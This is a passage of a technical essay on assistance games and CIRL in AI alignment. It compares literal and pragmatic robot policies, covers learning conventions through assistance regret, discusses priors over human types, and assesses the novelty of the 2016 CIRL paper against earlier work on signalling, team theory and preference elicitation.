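Let $b$ again be R's initial belief that H wants the wide shape. If $b$ is above 1/3, the literal and pragmatic robots both put the last block at the side whatever H did. If $b$ is below 1/3, the pragmatic robot still builds at the side, so H gets the wide shape if she starts at the side and the tall one if she starts on top. With the literal robot she gets the tall shape either way, because its response cancels her choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are therefore right that the pragmatic robot gives her more control, and this doesn't depend on what she is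 thinking.

Control is not the same as reward, though. An isolated expert who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then completes the wide shape. With isolated experts, the pragmatic robot earns

$$2b + (1-b) \cdot 1 = 1 + b$$

on average, and the literal robot earns $2(1-b)$, which is more whenever $b$ is below 1/3. At $b = 0.2$ the averages are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
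|---|---|---|
| Isolated expert | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If a share $q$ of people teach, the pragmatic robot is better once

$$q > \frac{1-3b}{1-b},$$

which is 50% at $b = 0.2$ but 98% at $b = 0.01$. If 70% of people taught, as in the tile data, the pragmatic robot would be the better choice for any $b$ between about 0.13 and 1/3. The share of people who teach may well differ from one task to another, so this is only an illustration.

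The reply is much stronger if H uses the robot more than once. A person who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can start on top next time. With the literal robot, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it no matter how much she learns, as long as the robot starts each task with the same low $b$. The tile experiment used single demonstrations, so people couldn't learn from the robot's mistakes, and Milli and Dragan's data can't show how much this matters.

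### Two players who learn together

If H and R interact many times, they can try to learn a convention instead of agreeing on one beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse this case in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In each of $T$ rounds, H sees a new goal $\theta_t$ and takes an action. R sees the action but not the goal, then responds, and both see the reward. The goals may follow any sequence, as long as it is fixed before play begins.

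They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the rewards the players earned with those of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H, \pi^R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H_t, \pi^R_t; \theta_t).$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the share of the best joint reward that the players aim for. For $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for H and R whose regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. Any average shortfall per round below 63% therefore shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and at that rate halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

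The method gives H and R different jobs. H looks at the goals she has had so far, computes a good pair of policies, and plays her half. She ignores R's behaviour and changes her plan rarely, on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ times. R runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each of H's actions, and each learner tracks which response has recently worked best. The total regret is at most the regret of H's plans plus what is lost while R adapts to them.

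With ten unmarked buttons, H could choose any of the 3,628,800 conventions and keep to it. R would make at most nine wrong guesses per button, or 90 in all, before learning it.

This method depends on R seeing the reward after each round. In the games of the earlier sections, R updated its belief only on H's actions, and it could never work out from those alone what an unmarked button meant. The method is also hard for H in harder games, because she has to do the coordinator's calculation herself, which suits a program better than a person.

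The players can learn faster if they agree beforehand on how to communicate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let H announce a change of plan with a secret sequence of actions and then spell out R's new policy in an agreed code. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes eight rounds and the new policy another ten. The chance that H ever gives the signal by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, which no method can improve on. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach this rate without an agreed code.

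### Where the 63% comes from

Unmarked buttons are an easy case because there is one for every goal. When H has fewer signals than goals, the players also have to decide which goals to tell apart. Suppose there are six equally likely goals, H has two buttons, and R has three possible responses but can use only one per button. Response A satisfies goals 1 to 3, response B satisfies goals 4 to 6, and response C satisfies goals 2 to 5. Using A and B satisfies every goal. A planner who picks responses one at a time, always taking the one that satisfies the most remaining goals, starts with C and satisfies only five.

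Finding the best pair in such games is the maximum coverage problem: choosing $k$ sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues derive their hardness result for assistance games from Feige's proof that guaranteeing more than a $1 - 1/e$ share of the best coverage is NP-hard. Their result applies even if H's actions affect the reward only through R.

A single planner who chose both policies would face the same 63% limit, so the hardness does not come from the lack of a coordinator. Learning separately does slow the players down, because the coordinator's regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ even without an agreed code.

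Separate players do lose more if the goals can depend on what they did earlier. Suppose there are three goals and two buttons, and R has to name the goal. The best fixed pair of policies gives each of the two most common goals a button and is right at least 2/3 of the time. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when H and R choose their policies independently in each round, there is always some goal they get right at most half the time. An opponent who knows the history can choose such a goal in every round, so their regret grows by at least 1/6 per round. A coordinator could randomly choose which goal goes without a button in each round and tell both players, who would then get each goal right 2/3 of the time.

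### What a fixed human leaves out

None of this has a counterpart in a POMDP with a fixed human, where the benchmark is R's best response to H's given policy. If H presses one of ten buttons at random and R guesses, R has no regret by that standard and earns 0.1 per round forever. Assistance regret is measured against a pair that earns 1, so by that measure R's regret is 0.9 per round. R can't remove this regret by learning, because it comes from H's policy.

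The result partly supports the sceptic, because R's half of the method is an ordinary single-agent learner that needs only its own actions and the rewards it sees. Any learner that adapts to change at the best possible rate will work. H has the harder task of choosing a good convention and keeping it fixed. A designer could therefore build R without solving a game, but the guarantee would hold only if H behaved as the theorem requires.

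### Making the human's type part of the hidden state

A sceptic could also reply that R doesn't have to know H's policy to plan against it. If R is unsure whether H is teaching, what biases she has or which convention she uses, the designer can treat this as one more hidden fact. Write $\xi$ for H's type. The transition probabilities become

$$P(s', \theta', \xi', a^H \mid s, \theta, \xi, a^R) = \pi^H_\xi(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta]\; \mathbb{1}[\xi' = \xi],$$

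and R keeps a joint belief about $\theta$ and $\xi$. This is still a POMDP, and R can choose actions that help it find out what kind of person it is dealing with.

The approach resolves the choice between a literal and a pragmatic robot in the grass example. If R knows that a share $q$ of people teach, then after seeing H on the pavement it assigns probability $(1-q)/(3-q)$ to the grass being allowed. It takes the shortcut if this probability exceeds 1/4, which happens when $q$ is below 1/3. R thus acts like the literal robot when few people teach and like the pragmatic robot when many do, and always earns as much as the better of the two.

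De Peuter and Kaski tested the idea by having their advisory robot help simulated people. Each simulated person, H, first picks an action and then considers R's suggestion. The better the suggestion looks to her, the more likely she is to switch.

In one task, H plans a day trip from 100 places to visit. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias and wouldn't consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. From 18 interactions onwards, people with the advisory robot had significantly better trips than those who worked alone or had a robot that learned the reward and took over the planning. De Peuter and Kaski also tried an advisor that assumed nobody had the bias and one that assumed everybody did. Once H had acted more than 11 times, both did significantly worse than the advisor that inferred whether each person had it.

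In the other task, H managed stock for three products and might be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. People working alone earned 123.7 on average, and those with the advisor earned 185.5. A robot that knew the true reward and made all the decisions earned 187.6. R's advice therefore closed nearly all of the gap between people working alone and this robot, though R didn't know the reward or H's bias at the start.

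In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) study a different arrangement, in which R proposes each action and H either allows it or takes a penalty to override it. (A centaur here is a human and an AI system that act as one.) R already has a reward function for the task but doesn't know how H makes decisions. In one simulation, H wants R to drive her to a vegan restaurant, but she gives in to temptation if the route passes a doughnut shop. R doesn't know how strong the temptation is or how much she minds overriding. If she minds a moderate amount, R first tries the direct route, she overrides it, and R then learns to take a detour that is two steps longer and avoids the shop. If she hardly minds overriding, she rejects the detour as well and R can't help.

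### What the prior has to contain

Both sets of experiments used simulated people whose behaviour came from the family of models that R considered possible. De Peuter and Kaski say they did not test what happens when the model of the human is wrong, and they expect that nobody could build a perfect one. A prior over types helps only if it gives some weight to a type close to the real person. Milli and Dragan found that a robot can use a much better-fitting mixture of types and still infer the reward no better.

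R's prior must also let it distinguish H's type from her goal. If H keeps rejecting a distant museum, she may be anchored to her route or she may dislike museums. De Peuter and Kaski cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that observations can't always separate a person's biases from her reward. The extreme case is unmarked buttons, where R considers all $N!$ conventions equally likely and sees only which buttons H presses. Every press then fits every goal equally well, and R never learns anything. It needs either feedback on its answers or a prior that makes some conventions more likely than others. With ten boxes, if R gives probability 1/2 to the convention that touching a box means "open this one" and spreads the rest evenly over all conventions, it expects to open the right box on its first attempt 55% of the time.

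A prior estimated from recordings also shares a weakness with a fixed model estimated from them. People may teach one robot and not another, so the share of people who teach depends partly on the robot's design.

The hardest human to include is one who is also trying to work out R's type, because this brings back the chain of beliefs about beliefs from interactive POMDPs. Çelikok and colleagues cut this chain short by modelling each player separately, assuming that each has a good enough model of the other. Their simulated human expects R to agree with her from the next step onwards, whatever R actually plans. This keeps R's problem a POMDP but excludes a human who adapts to R's plan or sets out to teach R.

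Two players who each treat the other as a fixed type can fail to coordinate even in a very simple game. Suppose the game has two objects and two buttons, and H and R start with opposite conventions. R fetches the wrong object. Each concludes that the other uses the opposite convention and switches to it, so R fetches the wrong object again in the next round. If R alone had switched, R would have fetched the right object from then on. R's assumption that H has a fixed type works when H keeps her policy fixed, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' method requires her to do for most of the game. But a prior over types gives her no reason to do so, and it doesn't determine which convention she should keep.

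## Was the reward-uncertainty framing new?

The problem of two players who need the same convention is much older than assistance games. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described signalling games, in which one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other sees only the signal and acts. Both want the action to suit the state. One of his examples was the sexton of a Boston church who would hang one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea, so that Paul Revere could raise the right alarm. The opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had used it.

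The game with unmarked buttons is a signalling game of this kind, with H as the sexton and R as Revere. But the priority claim is that the 2016 paper changed only the vocabulary, which goes further than saying that some part of the game is old. Several fields had already developed parts of the game, and the claim is much better supported for some parts than for others.

### One payoff, different information

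Lewis's game is a small case of a problem that the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). A team is a group of people who share one payoff but know different things. With two members, the problem is to find

$$\max_{\delta_1,\, \delta_2} \; \mathbb{E}\big[u(x, \delta_1(y_1), \delta_2(y_2))\big],$$

where $x$ is the state of the world, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are what the members know about it, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are rules that turn this knowledge into actions. If $x$ and $y_1$ are both $\theta$ and the second member knows nothing, this is an assistance game with a single step, and $\delta_1$ is H's decision rule.

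Teaching takes at least one more step, because R has to see H's action before choosing its own. In the simplest team problems, chance alone determines what each member knows, so nobody can inform a partner by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues classify their game as a Dec-POMDP, a general model that removes this restriction.

The sexton knows a fact about the world and H knows what she wants, but the mathematics is the same. In both cases the shared payoff depends on a variable that only one player sees, so an algorithm that finds a good lantern code would also find a good way for a cook to signal that she wants soup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't claim to have invented this structure.

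### Utility as the hidden variable

Team theory doesn't specify what the hidden variable represents. Research on preference elicitation, which studies how to find out what a person wants by asking her, had used it to represent the person's utility function since at least 2000. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) treated utility as a random variable with a known distribution, which a designer could estimate from the recorded preferences of earlier patients. Its test case was prenatal diagnosis. Both available tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that risk against the value of knowing the result. Clinicians often applied one utility function to everyone, and so recommended testing to all women over 35.

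The program asks the question whose answer should improve the decision most, updates its distribution, and stops when the expected loss from acting on what it knows falls below a threshold. To choose a strategy $\pi$, it uses the average utility of each outcome $o$, because

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, u(o)\right] = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[u(o)].$$

Chajewska and colleagues described this step as easy and well known. Sixteen years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included it in the CIRL paper as Theorem 2, under which a robot acting alone after the learning phase should maximise the reward for the average $\theta$ under its beliefs. They present the theorem as a straightforward extension of a 2007 result on inverse reinforcement learning.

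Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, turned the whole interview into a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function $u$, which never changes. R can ask a question $q$, which carries a cost, or make a decision, which ends the process and earns the user's expected utility. After a response $r$, R updates its belief by

$$P'(u) \propto \Pr(r \mid q, u)\; P(u).$$

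This is the belief update of the hidden-reward POMDP, with $u$ in place of $\theta$ and the response $r$ in place of H's action. The response model, $\Pr(r \mid q, u)$, corresponds to H's fixed policy and allows for mistaken answers.

Boutilier wanted a POMDP because a program that looks only one question ahead may not ask any. Suppose R can serve H a familiar dish for a reward of 0.7, or guess which of four other dishes is her favourite for a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each of the four is equally likely to be the favourite. Two yes-or-no questions would identify it. After one answer, R's best guess is right only half the time, so it would still serve the familiar dish. A one-step calculation therefore gives each question a value of zero. A planner that looks two steps ahead asks both questions if each reduces the reward by less than 0.15.

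So a model of a robot that plans under uncertainty about the reward it serves existed in 2002, four years before Fern and colleagues' first workshop paper. It also had a property that Hadfield-Menell counts among the attractions of assistance games. In his interview with Filan, he said that a robot with a narrow job will learn only the preferences that bear on that job, and that this follows from the definition of the game without any special rule. Boutilier made the same point about elicitation, observing that R has no reason to ask about the utility of an outcome that can't happen, because it doesn't affect the decision. The CIRL paper cites neither of these elicitation papers, though it does cite an earlier one by Boutilier on coordination.

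Elicitation does not model a human who chooses her answers with R's response in mind. Suppose there is only one new dish, its value to H is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the familiar dish is still worth 0.7. R asks whether H would rather have the new dish than a coin toss between the best possible meal (worth 1) and the worst (worth 0). An honest yes means the new dish is worth more than 0.5, so its expected value is 0.75 and R serves it. If H says no, R serves the familiar dish. Honest answers earn 0.725 on average.

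A person who values the new dish at 0.6 is worse off for answering honestly. If H knows how R will use her answer, she should say yes only when the new dish is worth more than 0.7, which raises the average to 0.745, the same as if R knew her exact value. But R could have achieved this by asking about 0.7 instead. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best number to ask about is always one at which two strategies tie. Elicitation researchers thus optimised the question and took H's way of answering as given. H's freedom to choose her answer matters more when R can't tailor the question, or when R asks nothing and only watches her cook.

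### Demonstrations chosen to inform

Research on optimal teaching had already dealt with people who choose what to show. In Cakmak and Lopes's 2012 method, a teacher picks the situations from which an expert will demonstrate a task, to leave the learner as little uncertainty about the reward as possible. The expert still demonstrates the task as if acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that one can read this method as an approximate strategy for H in their game, one that reduces R's uncertainty as much as possible at each step.

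A year later, Dragan and Srinivasa published *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), about movements that best communicate what the mover intends. The roles are reversed there, since the robot moves and the person watching has to work out its goal. Dragan later co-wrote the CIRL paper, which describes its own algorithm for instructive demonstrations as "analogous" to this work.

In both cases the researchers made informing the observer the objective, which it is not in an assistance game.

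| | What one player doesn't know | Is the payoff shared? | Does the model solve for the informed player's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling game | state of the world | yes | yes |
| Team theory | anything | yes | yes |
| Preference elicitation | H's utility | yes | no |
| Hidden-goal MDP | H's goal | yes | no |
| Optimal teaching | the reward | no, the teacher wants the learner to learn | yes |
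| Assistance game | H's reward | yes | yes |

Team theory is the only earlier framework that covers the assistance game, but it is too general to specify that only one player knows the reward. The earlier models built around a person's unknown utility or goal all treat her behaviour as given.

### What the 2016 paper claimed as new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed to have formally defined the problem of value alignment, not to have discovered it. Their paper opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. They also claimed as a contribution their treatment of H as "an actor in a decision problem that both actors collectively solve", which gives her a reason to teach the robot that she lacks in a hidden-goal MDP.

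The point was a criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, whose algorithms assume that the person is just doing the task well. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare supplies are and says what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A good learner asks questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does. Neither the explanations nor the questions fit a model in which R watches an expert who ignores it.

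Lewis's sexton already had an incentive to inform a partner, but the sexton's lanterns only signal. In an assistance game, H's actions both earn reward and convey information, so she may have to trade one against the other, and Theorem 3 shows that she sometimes should. Researchers on reward learning had mostly assumed that this trade-off did not arise.

The other claim, to have defined value alignment formally, depends on what $\theta$ stands for. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the model is "wrong but perhaps useful" and described two readings. $\theta$ could represent what would really be good for a person, which may well be constant but which she probably can't observe. It could also represent how she feels that day, which she can observe but which will change. The definition assumes that $\theta$ is constant and that the person observes it, so it fits a simple request, such as an order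 for soup, better than it fits a person's values.

### Employers without disobedient employees

Economists study misaligned purposes with principal–agent models, in which an employer (the principal) sets the pay of an employee (the agent) who has his own interests and whose effort the employer can't fully see. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell describes an example from Holmström and Milgrom. If a school ties pay to test scores, teachers may spend lessons on exam technique and neglect creative problem solving, which tests measure badly. A fixed salary can therefore produce better teaching than a bonus. A robot with an incomplete reward function goes wrong in a similar way, and it may do worse, because a teacher can use common sense to fill the gaps in a vague contract.

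The CIRL paper uses principal-agent vocabulary, calling H the "human or principal" and R the "robot or agent", but gives a different cause for misalignment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment between people arises because employees have desires of their own, whereas in AI it arises entirely because the principal knows something the agent doesn't. If anyone could write down the right reward function, a programmer could install it. CIRL therefore places the private information with the employer instead of the employee, and leaves pay out of the model.

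A principal–agent problem without a conflict of interest is a team problem. The paper therefore did not relabel principal–agent theory, which is about that conflict. The conflict returns if a robot serves two people who want different things, such as a designer and a user. Each then has a reason to hide or distort what they want, and the two-player game does not model this.

### How others judged its novelty

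Four anonymous referees reviewed the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for NIPS. One wrote that the work "seems novel", another called the model novel, and a third liked the "general unifying framework" but found the theoretical results "quite straightforward". Another referee found the results not particularly deep and wrote that the paper's main value depended on how realistic and important the new model was.

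The fourth referee doubted the paper's novelty, but the referee's reasons concern other things, such as the proofs, the notation and the assumption of expert demonstrations, an assumption the paper argues against. Another referee praised the discussion of related work as "very comprehensive", although it omits preference elicitation. No referee compared the paper with its closest predecessors, so the reviews are poor evidence for or against its claim to priority.

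Two later papers credit both hidden-goal MDPs and CIRL. The 2025 conference version of *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* says that assistance games are "based on" both, and Laidlaw and colleagues also credit the two. Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers, as well as the 2016 paper that called hidden-goal MDPs a special case. Two papers with a shared author aren't a consensus, and their citations don't show which idea came from which source. But they suggest that people close to CIRL no longer regard reward uncertainty as its invention.

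### A tool for studying how people convey goals

Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He explained that a researcher in a laboratory decides what a system should do, tests it and repairs it if it does something else. The mathematics of planning describes only the system and takes its objective as given, while an assistance game also models the researcher's part. It separates information about how the world will unfold from what he calls normative information, which is about how to value the results, and it provides a limited channel for the normative information.

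He gave natural language as an example. Under inverse reinforcement learning, a person who talks to a robot can only show it how she would like it to talk, not tell it what she wants. Her words describe her goals only if she chooses them for their effect on the robot's later actions, and to capture this, the model has to include her choice.

The same analysis shows a risk of rich communication. Suppose H can move around a maze without losing any reward while R watches. She could walk the route she likes for R to imitate, or she could spell out her entire reward function in a binary code of left and right moves. The code can convey far more, but if R decodes it wrongly, nothing limits the damage, and R might even minimise her reward. Imitation only requires that people do roughly what they want. Hadfield-Menell remarked that the code replaces the problem of specifying preferences with the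 problem of specifying how people specify them.

On this view, nobody has to build a robot that solves the game. He said that building one with the methods of the time would not meaningfully reduce the danger from very advanced systems, because those methods couldn't track uncertainty about goals well enough. Laidlaw and colleagues are more ambitious and propose assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training AI assistants on people's ratings. If that works on a large scale, the game will be more than a tool for analysis, but their own assistant planned around a fixed model of the human.

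### Does a new purpose count as an advance?

The sceptic's best argument is that the equations did not depend on the new purpose. Boutilier had already modelled unknown utility, Marschak and Radner had modelled teams, and Lewis had modelled the incentive to signal. Putting Boutilier's hidden variable into a Dec-POMDP gives the CIRL game, and referees found its theorems straightforward because little remained to prove. The framing also became famous mostly for a robot that asks questions, hedges and lets people switch it off. A robot that plans with the human's policy held fixed does all of that, so the most influential part of the framing has the clearest precedents.

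Defenders of the framing's novelty can reply that the precedents also reused old mathematics. Boutilier, who calls his formulation "quite direct", applied POMDPs from operations research to interviews. Chajewska and colleagues applied the value of information from decision analysis to patients. If a new use for a known model can't be an advance, the elicitation papers weren't advances either, and few people in applied mathematics can claim priority. A better test is whether the new use led researchers to results that the older fields had not been looking for.

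There is some evidence that the reward-uncertainty framing added something. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell considers a person who plays slot machines by staying with a machine that has just paid out and otherwise switching to another at random. She does badly on her own because she leaves the best machine whenever it fails to pay. Now suppose she only suggests a machine, and a robot that can't see the payouts decides which one to play. She suggests the machine it has just played only if that machine paid out, so the robot can infer every result and use the best known learning strategy. In simulation, this pair lost about as much reward as the best unassisted learner (3.5 against 3.2). Across a range of human strategies, those that revealed more about the best machine tended to be easier to assist.

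The example compares human strategies and shows that someone who gambles badly can be an excellent informant. A designer who takes H's policy as given has no reason to make that comparison, although the sceptic would be right that R's strategy here is an ordinary best response to a fixed human. The faster algorithm of Malik and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it relies on the exact combination of assumptions in CIRL: the human shares the reward, knows $\theta$ and has no other private information. General team theory is too broad for that shortcut to apply, and it is unnecessary in models with a fixed human.

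The priority claim is therefore right that reward uncertainty was not new, since it had been studied as a planning problem for at least fourteen years. But the 2016 paper changed more than the vocabulary. The field had treated demonstrations from the person whose reward is unknown as given data, and the paper instead modeled her as a player. That is a conceptual advance, though a smaller one than the phrase "a formal definition of the value alignment problem" suggests, and it is no reason to credit CIRL with the idea of an assistant that is unsure what its user wants.
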